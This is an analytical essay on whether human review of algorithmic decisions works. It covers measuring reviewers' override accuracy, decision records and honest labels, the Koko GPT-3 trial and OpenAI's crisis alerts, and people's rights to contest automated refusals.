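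The usual formulas assume that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of output. With *c* and *w* as before,

sensitivity *d′* = *z*(*c*) − *z*(*w*)

bias *b* = −½ [*z*(*c*) + *z*(*w*)]

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(10%) is about −1.28. For the benefits office, *d′* = −0.126 + 1.282 ≈ 1.16 and *b* ≈ 0.70. A *d′* of 0 would mean reviewers override right and wrong outputs at the same rate. A positive *b* means they lean towards accepting outputs.

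The formulas don't work if reviewers override none or all of the outputs of one kind, because *z* becomes infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a standard correction, which adds one half to the number of overrides and one to the number of outputs. With no wrong overrides in 160 outputs, the corrected rate would be 0.5/161, or about 0.3 percent.

According to the same paper, if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a reviewer should override only when the evidence is at least (1 − *e*)/*e* times as likely to appear with a wrong output as with a right one, where *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong. That ratio is 4 in the test, where a fifth of the outputs were wrong, and 19 in live use, where one in twenty is.

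After its failed test, the office could reduce the damage by telling reviewers to be more cautious about overturning outputs. But with a *d′* of 1.16, even at the ideal threshold they would catch only about 2 percent of wrong outputs and overturn 0.1 percent of right ones. Per 1,000 claims, that would remove 1.2 errors and add 0.8. If both kinds of error matter equally, review will be worth its cost only if reviewers get better at recognising mistakes, which takes better information or more expertise.

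Langer and colleagues also apply the method to unfair outputs, where the office must first choose a standard of fairness. If the standard is that nationality must not change the result, testers can plant two claims that are identical except for nationality. If the standard is equal error rates across groups, no single output breaks it, so testers can't check it by testing individual reviewers.

### Results that mislead

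An office can learn very little about the quality of human review from a raw override rate. In the worked example, reviewers override 11.75 percent of live outputs, but only 22.5 of those 117.5 overrides, or about 19 percent, are right. Without that second figure, the override rate could easily be mistaken for a sign of healthy independence. An office can estimate the share of correct overrides with little effort by auditing a sample.

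High agreement between reviewers and a system is just as ambiguous. EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed its recommendations in 95 percent of cases. If a system is wrong 5 percent of the time, officers could reach that rate by overriding only the wrong outputs, which would leave no errors, or by overriding 5 percent of outputs at random, which would nearly double the errors. Managers can also keep override rates low. When Polish job centres used software to sort jobseekers into three categories, some local managers discouraged or forbade their advisers from changing the result.

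*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that test accuracy can hide a difference in how readily people override a system. Suppose the office tries a second screen design, and reviewers using it override 6 of the 40 wrong outputs and 4 of the 160 right ones. With either design, 162 of the 200 final decisions are correct. In live use, though, the second design leads to about 66 errors per 1,000 claims, compared with 122.5 for the first, because its users override fewer correct outputs.

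Planted errors are usually more common in a test than real errors are in live claims, because a test with a 5 percent error rate would need 800 claims to include 40 errors. In the 200-claim test, review removed 18 errors and added 16, so errors fell from 40 to 38. That slight improvement may not hold for live claims, so the office has to apply the two override rates to the live error rate.

Even this correction assumes that reviewers stay equally alert when errors are rare. If they don't, the live catch rate may be well below 45 percent. Reviewers may also overturn fewer correct outputs once they stop expecting mistakes. Hidden test claims at a realistic rate are the best way to measure both effects, though collecting enough of them can take months.

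Reviewers who know they are being watched will probably read more carefully than usual. If they spend 12 minutes on each claim during a test but only 3 normally, the test did not measure their usual review. The office can tell staff that test claims will appear during the year without saying when, and compare how long reviewers spend on test and live claims.

### How review changes with practice

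Reviewers also change as they get used to a system. They may come to trust it too much, grow tired of its alerts or learn when it is reliable. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

They define four effects, illustrated here with an invented result from the benefits office. All the caseworkers in this example decide claims in the same week, six months into a trial.

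| Caseworkers' experience | Errors per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|
| Have never had the software | 130 |
| Get it for the first time this week | 100 |
| Have had it throughout | 120 |
| Had it until this week, now work without it | 140 |

The *immediate effect* of the software is 30 fewer errors, which is what a short test with new users would measure. The *habituation effect* is 20 more errors, the difference between long-term and first-time users. Together they make the *global effect*, the office's overall result of 10 fewer errors. The *skilling effect* is 10 more errors, the difference between people who have just lost the software and people who never had it. The Polish colonoscopy study couldn't isolate this effect because it had no group of doctors who had never used AI.

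Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge design" to measure all four effects. It randomly assigns people to keep the software throughout, never have it, receive it at staggered dates or lose it at staggered dates. A common alternative is to decide at random, for each claim a caseworker handles, whether they see the software's output. This biases the results if habits formed on one claim carry over to the next.

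The staggered design gives less precise estimates because it divides the staff into more groups. An office with five reviewers can't get meaningful results from it alone and would need to join with other offices. The software also has to stay the same during the trial, which is hard to arrange when the vendor keeps updating the language model.

### What to do after a failed test

If reviewers can't recognise errors, it may help to redesign the review to give them better information, more time or feedback on past decisions. Walter reports an experiment in which explaining a biased algorithm helped people notice the bias but didn't improve their decisions, while feedback improved both. He expects feedback to work best where the task, the software and the staff stay the same.

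If the main problem is wrong overrides, a second officer could confirm each override before it takes effect. If that officer upheld 80 percent of the right overrides and 15 percent of the wrong ones, then for every 1,000 claims, review would remove 18 errors and add about 14, leaving about 46. The second officer would do fewer than 120 extra readings per 1,000 claims. The office would have to test this second check as well.

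*Narrow the system's use, or the review.* The software may be reliable for salaried tenants and poor for the self-employed, in which case the office can return self-employed claims to caseworkers. Gaube and colleagues give a medical version, in which a hospital committee limits an AI to certain patient groups. The office can also send reviewers only those claims where they are likely to help. At the rates in the worked example, review reduces errors only where the software is wrong more than

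*w* / (*c* + *w*) = 0.10 / 0.55 ≈ 18%

of the time. Blurred scans might meet that condition, while clean electronic payslips almost certainly wouldn't.

Withdrawing the system is the right answer if the software with the best available review does worse than caseworkers alone, or if it makes grave errors that nobody can reliably catch. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, written while the EU was debating its AI Act, proposed a similar rule that nobody should deploy a system in its current form if oversight can't prevent its biases. Withdrawal is much harder once an office has dismissed the staff who used to do the work, which is a good reason to test before adoption, as Green proposes.

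If the software alone makes 50 errors and review raises that to 122.5, the office may serve tenants better by removing the review step. Walter argues that the law should limit or even prohibit oversight that makes decisions worse. Institutions tend to add oversight instead. *What else do we need to consider*, from the British regulator ICO, for example, lists extra human oversight among the possible responses to problems found in a sample of decisions, along with changing thresholds and retraining the model. Extra oversight makes sense only if the added reviewers can do the job.

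The office should still check random samples after it removes the review step, and tenants still need someone who can hear an appeal. It must also check whether the reviewer did other work, such as explaining refusals, that the error count left out. Where the law requires a person to decide, as it often does for refusals, the office has to make the review work or stop using the software for those decisions.

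## Showing who or what is acting

Testing can show how reviewers perform across many claims, but a tenant who opens a refusal letter wants to know whether anybody looked at her claim and what they did. She could receive the same letter, with the same printed signature, whether a caseworker studied her claim for 12 minutes or nobody opened it.

### A window in the door

The idea of designing software so that people can see one another act is older than the current AI systems. Erickson and Kellogg (2000), in *Social Translucence*, describe a door at their workplace that opened from a stairwell into a hallway and could hit anyone coming the other way. A sign asking people to open it slowly did little good. A glass panel in the door would work better, for three reasons:

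- *Visibility.* People notice a face or a movement more readily than a printed sign.
- *Awareness.* Someone who sees you behind the door knows that opening it fast would hurt you, and most people have learned not to do that.
- *Accountability.* Even someone who doesn't care about hurting you will open the door slowly, because they know that you saw them see you.

Accountability has a looser meaning here than it does for Bovens. The person behind the door can complain, but can't impose a penalty or summon anyone to explain themselves.

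Benefits software usually lets the caseworker see the tenant's rent, wages and household, but lets the tenant see nothing about the caseworker. A manager's secret log of how long each caseworker spends on a file is also one-sided. It can't make caseworkers more careful if they don't know about it, and they will reasonably feel spied on when they find out. Erickson and Kellogg note that awareness and accountability usually occur together in a physical space but can easily become separated in software.

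Erickson and Kellogg chose the word "translucence" over "transparency" because some things should stay hidden. In an election, voters should not have to answer to others for their votes, but the people who count the votes should answer to everybody. In a benefits office, the manager who sets a threshold for thousands of claims should likewise answer to everybody. The caseworker also uses public power and must answer for it, but an appeal officer and an auditor can ensure this without the public knowing the caseworker's name.

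People also need to see each other's limits. Erickson and Kellogg watched 30 authors organise a book by moving their chapters around on the floor of a room. Those who moved a chapter usually explained why to whoever stood nearby, although no rule required it. Nobody expected them to consult an author across the room, because everyone could see the distance. The tenant can't see the caseworker's limits. If the caseworker can correct her income but can't change the threshold, the letter should say so, or she may spend her appeal contesting the threshold with someone who can't change it.

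### Who did what, when and why

Ehsan, Liao and colleagues (2021) applied a related idea, social transparency, to AI advice in *Expanding Explainability*. In their workshops, 21 people from eight technology companies wanted to know who had done what with the AI's earlier advice, when, and why. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) notes that an organisation can add this information without changing the AI model or understanding how it works.

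The researchers then interviewed 29 people who used or built AI systems. Each played a salesperson whose software recommended a price of $100, and named their own price. They then saw whether three colleagues had accepted the AI's price in similar cases and whether each sale had succeeded, along with a comment giving the reason and the colleague's name, photo, job title and the date. Afterwards, 26 of the 29 lowered their price, from an average of about $111 to $74. Average confidence rose from 6.4 to 8.3 out of 10.

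The study doesn't show that the new prices were better, because the scenario had no correct price and there was no comparison group. One of the colleagues was a director who had sold below cost to keep a customer, and several participants took this as permission to do the same. They may have learned about the company's priorities or just copied the director. Participants also worried about groupthink.

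One of them, a cybersecurity analyst, said that such a record would be very useful in an audit after an attack but has a "dark side" in organisations that like to watch their staff. The same analyst liked knowing that a colleague had made a similar choice because it "distributes the risk". That knowledge may give a reviewer the courage to override a bad output, but it could equally let several people make the same mistake because each feels protected by the others' choices.

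Participants ranked what happened and why it happened almost equally high, and well above who did it and when. If that holds in a benefits office, staff could learn most of what they need from colleagues' decisions without seeing anyone's name.

### Conduct that colleagues can recognise

Ethnographers, who study work by watching people do it, use "accountable" in another sense. Conduct is accountable if colleagues can see what someone is doing and recognise it as a proper way to do the job. In *Holding AI to Account*, Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield (2022) use their earlier studies of British breast cancer care to show how this works.

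In one study, a paper form travelled with each woman's mammograms. The radiographer who took the images noted her medical history and marked a sketch of the breast. The first radiologist recorded whether to recall her and added a comment, such as "new", and a second radiologist then did the same. In team meetings, the radiologist, the pathologist and the clinician presented their findings in turn while others took notes, asked questions and corrected the file. Anyone could see who had contributed what, and an unusual step would be easy to notice.

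A prototype computer system fitted badly into this work because it marked suspicious areas on the mammograms without giving reasons, so radiologists had to supply their own. One dismissed a row of markers as "all on innocent things". Another had seen the system mark flaws along the edge of the film before. Procter and colleagues call this accumulated experience a "biography" of the system and propose that staff build it together as a searchable record of past outputs, people's responses and what turned out to be true. Nobody has yet shown that such a record improves decisions, but radiologists would at least not have to rely on their own memories.

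The form also has two weaknesses that a digital record should avoid. The second radiologist could see the first one's comment, so their readings were less independent than the procedure implied. The radiologists also wrote for each other. A colleague could presumably understand "BT I think, HRT related", but the woman would have learned almost nothing from it. A decision record needs at least one field in words that the affected person can follow.

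### A decision record, field by field

The table shows a record for one claim in the invented housing benefit office. The tenant earns £1,350 a month and gets a £720 bonus once a year.

| Field | Example | What people can check with it | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System version | 4.2, installed 5 October 2026 | Whether a known fault affected the claim | Tenant, staff, auditor |
| Source of key figures | Income of £2,070 a month, typed by contractor's worker C-317 from a cropped scan | Which earlier step caused an error | Tenant sees the figure and that a person typed it; auditor also sees the worker's number |
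| System output | Refuse; score 0.81 | What would have happened without review | Tenant and auditor; the reviewer only after making a first judgement |
| Threshold | Scores above 0.70 count as doubtful; set by the benefits manager, whom the office names, on 2 March 2026 | Who has to justify the rule | Everyone |
| First judgement | Pay; income about £1,410 a month; locked at 10:09 | Whether the output changed the reviewer's mind | Appeal officer and auditor; the tenant if she contests; a second reader only after making their own |
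| Time spent | 11 minutes; payslip and employer's letter opened | Whether the reviewer could have read the evidence | Appeal officer and auditor; managers see team figures only |
| Final decision | Pay; 10:16 | Whether the reviewer overrode the output | Tenant, staff, auditor |
| Reasons | "The £720 bonus is yearly. The cropped scan left out the word 'annual'." | Whether the decision fits the documents | Tenant, staff, auditor |
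| Reviewer | Caseworker, staff number 27 | Whether one person's errors recur | Tenant sees the role and a number for this case; auditor can obtain the name |

Without the second field, someone reading the record would probably think the software had misjudged the claim, when it had worked correctly from a wrong figure. The figure was wrong because of how the office cropped its scans. The contractor's worker wasn't careless, since the word "annual" was missing from the image they saw. The same cropping has probably affected other tenants.

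Reviewers, like engineers, need to know which version of a system they are looking at. *Visibility Allocation Systems* (Ionescu, Forsberg and colleagues, 2025) points out that systems that choose what people see change so often that it becomes unclear which version an evaluation applies to. A caseworker who remembers that the software "always gets bonuses wrong" may be remembering a version the office has since replaced.

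The reviewer's first judgement is the most sensitive entry. Suppose a reviewer writes "pay", sees that the software proposes a refusal, and then refuses. The reviewer may have a good reason, such as a second payslip they had overlooked, but the tenant and anyone hearing her appeal would still want to know about the change. Reviewers who expect tenants to read every first judgement may write something vaguer, so the table lets the tenant see this field only if she contests the decision.

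Four seconds on a 20-page file proves that nobody read it, but a longer time, such as eleven minutes, doesn't prove that anyone read the payslip.

The office should keep this record for accepted outputs too. The software can fill in every field except the first judgement and the reasons, which matters because busy people don't contribute to records for the benefit of others. One of Ehsan and colleagues' participants, who worked with cancer doctors, said it was very hard to get the doctors to give a system any feedback. Staff should not be able to edit a locked entry, and should correct mistakes by adding a new one.

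### Koko and the disputed label

In mental health support, people may care who wrote a message as much as what is in it. Koko is a non-profit service where people in distress get short supportive messages from other users. More than 2 million people have used it, most of them adolescents, according to a New Scientist report in the AI Incident Database. In October 2022, Koko let helpers draft replies with GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Helpers could edit each draft, send it unchanged, or reject it, according to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*.

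The dispute began in January 2023, when co-founder Rob Morris described the trial in a Twitter thread, which Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023) quotes. Koko had supported about 4,000 people and used AI in some 30,000 messages. Recipients rated these messages significantly higher than messages that humans wrote alone, and response times halved to "well under a minute". But Morris added that "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine ..."

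Many readers took this to mean that Koko had deceived vulnerable people and told them later. Morris denied this, telling Vice that each message carried the note "written in collaboration with kokobot" and that Koko had introduced users to the bot when they joined. He told Gizmodo that the "people" in his tweet were himself and his team, who had come to find the messages formulaic. But the newsletter article *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent* says the trial took place without users' "explicit knowledge or consent". It also gives different figures, reporting that the bot offered drafts for 30,000 posts and that helpers accepted about half.

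If Morris's later account is right, the trial provides very little evidence about how recipients react to learning that AI helped write a message. Recipients had the label from the start, though some may not have read it. They still rated the messages highly, and it was the team that was disappointed.

The label "Written in collaboration with kokobot" was still weak, because it covered both replies that a helper had completely rewritten and replies that a helper had sent after a glance. Morris said that he could increasingly tell which replies were largely unedited, and that this changed how they felt. Meanwhile, Koko was promising to connect users of the chat platform Discord with "real people who truly get you". A real person did send each reply, but the promise suggests much more involvement than that.

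Critics also objected to the way Koko ran the trial. No ethics board had reviewed it. Morris argued that at a university it would have been exempt from informed consent, because Koko collected no identifying information and users had agreed to its terms. The psychiatrist John Torous told Gizmodo that anyone departing from standard care should "overly disclose" what they are doing, since people seeking this kind of help are vulnerable. The medical ethicist Art Caplan, quoted in *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns*, said that anyone wanting to set back AI in mental health should "start exactly this way". Torous has the better argument about disclosure. Koko could have put a clear disclosure above each message with almost no effort, and it would have been useful to learn if this made recipients like the messages less.

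Morris could recognise GPT-3's style, but that model is many generations old. Current models write far less predictably, so recipients depend more on being told when a model wrote the text.

### When a person looks at a crisis

Services now use software both to draft replies and to detect when someone may be in danger. New England Psychologist's *Koko Used GPT-3 AI Without Informed Consent from Users* reports that Koko became an add-on that alerts administrators of online communities when a user seems to be struggling. Chatbot companies have built similar alerts for families. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, introduced parental controls in March 2025, and that OpenAI announced its own that September.

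OpenAI has described its procedures in the most detail. They differ according to who is at risk.

| Situation | When a person looks | Who may hear about it |
|---|---|---|
| A teenager whose account is linked to a parent's may be considering self-harm | After software flags the conversation | The parents, unless they have opted out |
| An adult who has named a trusted contact may be at serious risk of self-harm | After software flags the conversation and ChatGPT has warned the user | The trusted contact |
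| Someone is planning to hurt others | After software sends the conversation to a special queue | Police, if reviewers see an imminent threat of serious physical harm |

The rule about threats to others comes from OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025). At that time, the company did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. A month later, it made a possible exception for teenagers. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* describes a small trained team that reviews each flag and contacts the parents if it sees signs of acute distress. If the team thinks a child is in danger and can't reach the parents, it might contact the police, according to MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen's death*. HLTH's *OpenAI Introduces Parental Controls With Mental Health Notifications* (2025) reports that OpenAI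 accepts that some of these alerts will be false alarms.

These alerts help only the families who set them up. According to an article in the Oman Observer, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a non-profit that campaigns for children's safety online, said the controls were hard to set up and "very easy for teens to bypass".

Adults got a version of their own in May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the steps:

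1. The user names one adult, who must accept the invitation within a week.
2. If software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with them directly and suggests ways to begin.
3. A small team of specially trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
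4. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up in a worrying way. The message contains no chat details or transcript.

Telling the user first is honest and gives them a chance to make the call themselves. It may also lead some people to stop talking or to remove the contact, which they can do at any time. The message to the contact is also sensibly limited, because a friend needs to know to check in but doesn't need to read the conversation.

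OpenAI's statement that every notification "undergoes trained human review" is easy to misunderstand. People look only at what the software has flagged, so they can stop a false alarm but can't notice a case that the software missed. Suppose that 100 users are at serious risk, and the software flags 80 of them along with 400 who are not. Reviewers confirm 70 of the 80 and mistakenly confirm 20 of the 400. Contacts then receive 90 alerts, of which 70 are right. Without reviewers they would have received 480 alerts, with only 80 right, and many would soon have stopped taking them seriously. But 30 people at risk get no alert, and no person ever looked at 20 of them. (These figures are invented. OpenAI could make its procedure much easier to judge by publishing real ones, including how often it meets the one-hour aim.)

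Some responses to a user in distress need no person. In September 2025, OpenAI said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would start moving conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower model that reasons before it answers. ChatGPT also suggests helplines. A user who notices the change in tone could easily think a person has joined the conversation, so it should be clear that they are still talking to software.

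### What visibility costs

A human reviewer who checks a crisis alert may read some of the most private things a stranger has ever written. The service can reduce this intrusion by showing reviewers only the relevant part of the conversation and hiding the account name until they decide to send an alert. It should also tell users when they sign up that a reviewer may read their messages, because someone in the middle of a crisis can't be expected to study a privacy policy.

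Staff lose privacy too, because a record of when a caseworker opened each document also shows when they took a break. If managers use the record to rank caseworkers by speed, caseworkers will read less, and the reviews it was meant to verify will get worse. Managers can do most of their job with team figures, and auditors can look at individual times when they have a reason to. Staff should know exactly what the software logs and who can see it.

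Showing people's names exposes them to harassment. A content moderator whose name appears under a removed post may hear from thousands of angry strangers, and a caseworker in a small town may run into the tenant whose case they decided. Several participants in Ehsan and colleagues' study suggested showing a person's general position instead of a name. This is usually enough, because a tenant who reads "a benefits caseworker" knows what kind of judgement they got.

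However, a role name identifies the person if only one person holds the role, such as an office's only senior appeals officer. If all 20 caseworkers appear under the same title, nobody outside can tell whether one of them made every bad decision. A pseudonymous identifier solves the second problem. The office gives each caseworker a fixed number for internal use and keeps the list of names with somebody outside the team, such as its legal officer, who opens it only for a complaint or an audit and records each time they do. Letters carry a different number for each case, so that tenants can't identify a caseworker by pooling their letters online. The manager who sets the rules should appear by name, because measures meant to protect junior staff could otherwise hide the people with the most power.

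Human review also takes time. Koko's drafts halved the wait for a reply, but even an hour is a long wait for somebody in immediate danger. In a crisis, the software should offer a helpline immediately, without waiting for a reviewer, and make clear that the offer is automatic. A reviewer can then decide what to do about the alert. A delay is easier to justify for a benefit refusal, because the tenant would gladly wait a day for a correct answer.

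A human name can also lead people to trust a process more than they have reason to. People interviewed by Ehsan and colleagues described "transitive trust", meaning they were more willing to trust an AI because coworkers they trusted used it. A caseworker's printed signature can have the same effect when software wrote and sent the letter by itself. The tenant may decide not to appeal because she thinks an experienced caseworker has considered her case.

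### Rules for labels

A label should describe what happened in the particular case. "Our staff oversee all decisions" may be true of an office where someone checks a chart once a week, and a tenant can't learn from it how her own claim was handled. Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend* says "the process isn't fully automated" about OpenAI's alerts. This is correct but would make a poor label, because the same could be said of almost any process.

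"Reviewed by a person" is justified only if all of these facts hold:

- A person opened this case before the outcome took effect. Reading a sample of similar cases doesn't count.
- They saw the evidence, such as the payslips or the relevant messages, as well as the software's summary.
- They had the authority and a practical way to change the outcome.
- They had enough time to read what they opened, judged by how long a proper review of such a case takes.
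- The decision record supports each of these points, and someone outside the team checks a sample of records.

The label does not show that the review was good. An office that wants to write "checked for errors" needs test results showing that its reviewers find errors. When the facts don't support a label, the office can usually use a more modest one.

| Label | What must be true |
|---|---|
| "Decided by a caseworker, with help from software" | The caseworker reached the decision from the evidence and could have chosen any lawful outcome |
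| "Proposed by software and reviewed by a caseworker" | All five facts above |
| "Decided by software. Staff check some decisions afterwards." | Nobody necessarily opened this case, and the checks really take place |
| "Drafted by AI and edited by another user" | The helper read the draft and changed more than a word or two |
| "Drafted by AI and sent by another user without changes" | The helper could have edited or rejected it |
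| "Automatic message" | No person took part in this message |

The office can have its software choose the label from the decision record, so that nobody is tempted to pick the most flattering one. If a field is missing, the software should use the weaker wording. The label belongs at the top of the letter or message, so that people see it before deciding how far to rely on the rest. It should also state the person's role accurately. OpenAI calls its reviewers "specially trained people" and says that more than 260 physicians inform its work, but this doesn't mean that a physician has read a particular user's conversation.

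Before using any of these labels, the office should show them to a few dozen claimants and ask what they think happened to the claim. If many believe that "reviewed by a caseworker" means someone recalculated their whole award, the wording needs to change, even if a caseworker did review the claim.

ProPublica reported that doctors signed Cigna's PxDx refusals in batches without opening the files. If so, "reviewed by a doctor" would have been a false label under these rules. An accurate label would have been "Refused by software and approved in a batch by a doctor who did not open your file".

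## Giving affected people a person who must answer

A tenant who learns from an accurate label that a caseworker reviewed her claim may still have nobody to argue with. Suppose the invented housing benefit office counts everything on the latest payslip as monthly pay. It would calculate the income of the tenant with the £720 yearly bonus as £2,070 a month and refuse her claim for exceeding its £1,500 limit. If it had spread the bonus over the year, her monthly income would have been £1,410.

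The office can offer her four kinds of response.

| | What the tenant gets | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The news that there is a decision, whether software took part, and how long she has to respond | "We used software to assess your claim. You have one month to appeal." |
| Reasons | Why the office refused | "Your income is £2,070 a month. The limit is £1,500." |
| Recourse | What she could change to get a different result | "You would qualify with a payslip under £1,500." |
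| Contest | A chance to argue that the decision or its rule is wrong, before someone who can change it | "My bonus comes once a year, so you shouldn't count it as monthly pay." |

Software could produce the first three without anyone looking at her claim again. To contest the refusal, she needs a person who must listen and has the authority to act.

### Why recourse can leave a bad rule in place

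Recourse works well when the rule is sound. A tenant who forgot to send a document needs to know which one, and arguing about the rule would waste her time. But in this case, the easiest advice is for the tenant to apply again next month, when her payslip won't include a bonus. That would probably work, but she would lose a month's benefit, the office would record an ordinary approval, and the rule would keep rejecting other tenants with bonuses. Tenants who heard about the workaround would time their applications to avoid bonus months.

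Recourse also doesn't help people who can't change what counted against them, such as their age or an old debt. They can still argue that the office shouldn't count it.

Reasons alone don't enable people to challenge a decision either. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) gives the example of a loan applicant whose lender says it refused her because of a short credit history and high debts. She understands the refusal, but she can't check whether the lender had correct data about her, test whether different data would change the result, or compare herself with similar applicants.

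Stewart looked for evidence of this problem in 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among the 120 that had ended, people challenging a decision succeeded in 101 of the 109 cases where they had obtained at least some evidence about how the system worked, and in 1 of the 11 where they had obtained none. Stewart warns that the difference almost certainly reflects which cases reach a court or regulator. The search deliberately included published enforcement actions and large settlements, which are mostly successes. The coding probably adds to the difference, because people counted as having partial evidence if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, which is easier for people with strong cases. So the cases can't show how much access to evidence would help someone who now has none.

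Evidence is sometimes not enough. Six of the eight cases that failed despite evidence were against online platforms, which the American law Section 230 shields from liability for what their users post.

### Designing for contest

In the United States, most proposals for regulating AI rely on system-wide measures such as audits and impact assessments. Kaminski and Urban (*The Right to Contest AI*, 2021) argue that individuals should also have a right to contest AI decisions. They model this right on due process, the legal principle that people should get notice and a hearing when an authority decides something important about them.

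Existing procedures for challenging a decision differ in two ways. The law can specify the procedure precisely in advance or leave it open to later interpretation, and it can regulate only the procedure or also say when the person should win. A benefits office that promises "a fair opportunity to respond" keeps its flexibility, but a claimant will struggle to prove that it broke the promise. If it promises an answer within six weeks from someone new to the case, she can check whether it delivered. But if no rule says when she should win, the office could keep that promise and still reject every appeal.

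In *Shaping Our Tools*, Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan (2020) want designers to build ways of contesting a system's outputs into the system itself, instead of leaving challenges to later appeals. They write mainly about professionals, such as lawyers who use software to pick out the relevant documents in a lawsuit. They adopt three principles from a team that designed software for assessing psychotherapists: introduce the system in stages with expert users, let users trace each prediction back to its source, and let them record disagreements while someone watches for effects across many cases. They call contestable design "a research agenda, not a suite of settled techniques".

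The same idea could help the tenant before she needs to appeal. When she applies, the office could show her the £2,070 figure and ask whether she earns that every month. She would say no, and a caseworker could correct the figure before the software scores the claim.

A serious objection to relying on appeals is that they burden the people least able to use them. A tenant who is ill or works two jobs may give up, while a better-off neighbour appeals and wins. The office might then treat the small number of appeals as proof that its decisions are good.

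This is a strong reason not to rely on appeals alone, but it doesn't justify abolishing them. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out that a challenge to one decision can uncover a systemic error. The neighbour's appeal could help the tenant who gave up, if somebody checks who else the error affected. The office can also do more of the work itself. For example, it could be required to show that its income figure is right once a tenant disputes it.

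### Canada's visa triage

Canada's immigration department uses software to sort applications for temporary resident visas, which cover visits and other short stays. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, compared the official account of this system with what applicants tell each other. For the official account, they read the department's Algorithmic Impact Assessment (a standard government questionnaire) and a review of the model by Canada's National Research Council. For the applicants' accounts, they collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration, the earliest from June 2021. They used software to sort the posts into 42 groups by topic, then closely read the three groups specifically about these visas, which contained about 5 percent of the posts, or roughly 160.

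According to the assessment, the department follows a version of the rule that software may approve but never refuse. The software sorts applications by complexity and finds some applicants eligible automatically. Officers screen those applicants on other grounds, make the final decision on every application, and make all the refusals. They don't see the software's rules or analysis, so neither can influence their decisions. The model is a decision tree, which reaches its result through a series of simple questions. The council suggested experimenting with more complex models, but the department kept the tree because it is easier to explain.

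Applicants get little of that explanation. Only nine of the assessment's 65 risk questions require a long answer. The department gives few details of what information the software uses, how it defines complexity, or how the sorting affects what happens next. It mentions bias tests and audit trails but has not published many of the documents. It rates the system's effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact".

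On Reddit, applicants tried to work out the rules from each other's results. One asked about a friend who needed a visa for a four-hour layover. The friend had reported having 1,500 Canadian dollars for the stay, and an officer refused the visa partly because the friend's finances were "insufficient". The poster asked, "Is this not enough?" Others compared waiting times and found that the official estimate had risen from around 210 days to over 390, while one person had waited 270. A pregnant woman whose parents had already been refused visas wondered whether to apply again before the birth or wait, because another refusal might count against them. Some asked whether a US visa or a particular nationality would speed things up. The assessment refers to bias testing by gender but has little about nationality.

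In the replies, people improvised recourse by advising each other to show that they owned property, get a letter from their employer approving leave, and avoid any hint that they wanted to immigrate. Nobody in the discussion could confirm that this worked. Das and colleagues point out that such advice helps people with typical cases more than those with unusual ones. They also warn that it may encourage applicants to misrepresent themselves, which would lead to more checks and longer delays for others.

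The posts can't show that the software treated anyone unfairly. Officers made the refusals, and a long wait could be due to the sorting, a shortage of staff or a missing document. People who post on Reddit probably aren't typical applicants, and the researchers couldn't retrieve deleted posts. But the study is good evidence that a system can satisfy its official reviewers and still leave applicants guessing.

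Hiding the software's analysis from officers is a sensible way to protect their judgement, but the officer who signs a refusal then can't tell the applicant how the software sorted the application. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) sees the same priority in most research on human oversight, which examines whether a judge, doctor or caseworker exercises sound judgement with AI support. Ji's central question is whether the person the decision affects can still understand, question and reshape it.

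Ji offers no data for this, and the two questions are hard to separate. The tenant's objection does little good if the reviewer has three minutes and no documents. Still, a benefits office could give its reviewers plenty of time, test them with planted errors and get excellent results without ever hearing from a tenant.

### Legal rights after the decision

European law gives people several rights after a refusal, separate from the rules on reviewing a case beforehand. These rights cover different decisions, and only some of them lead to a new decision.

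In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a woman known as CK a mobile contract costing €10 a month. It did so because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, had rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her only that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". According to the Viennese court that referred the case, the score the agency disclosed to her suggested that her credit was very good.

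The Court of Justice held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of such decisions, mainly so that they can give their point of view and contest the result. The agency had to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that CK could understand which of her data it had used. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because she couldn't be expected to follow it. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. A country can't make a general rule denying people access whenever trade secrets are involved.

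The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result, which is the information a person needs for recourse. That information may reveal a strange rule, but it doesn't show whether the company has a good reason for it. The judgment applies only to automated decisions, so it may not help someone whose case a caseworker really decided.

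*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, partly fills that gap by letting affected people ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of most kinds of high-risk system, even if a person makes the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

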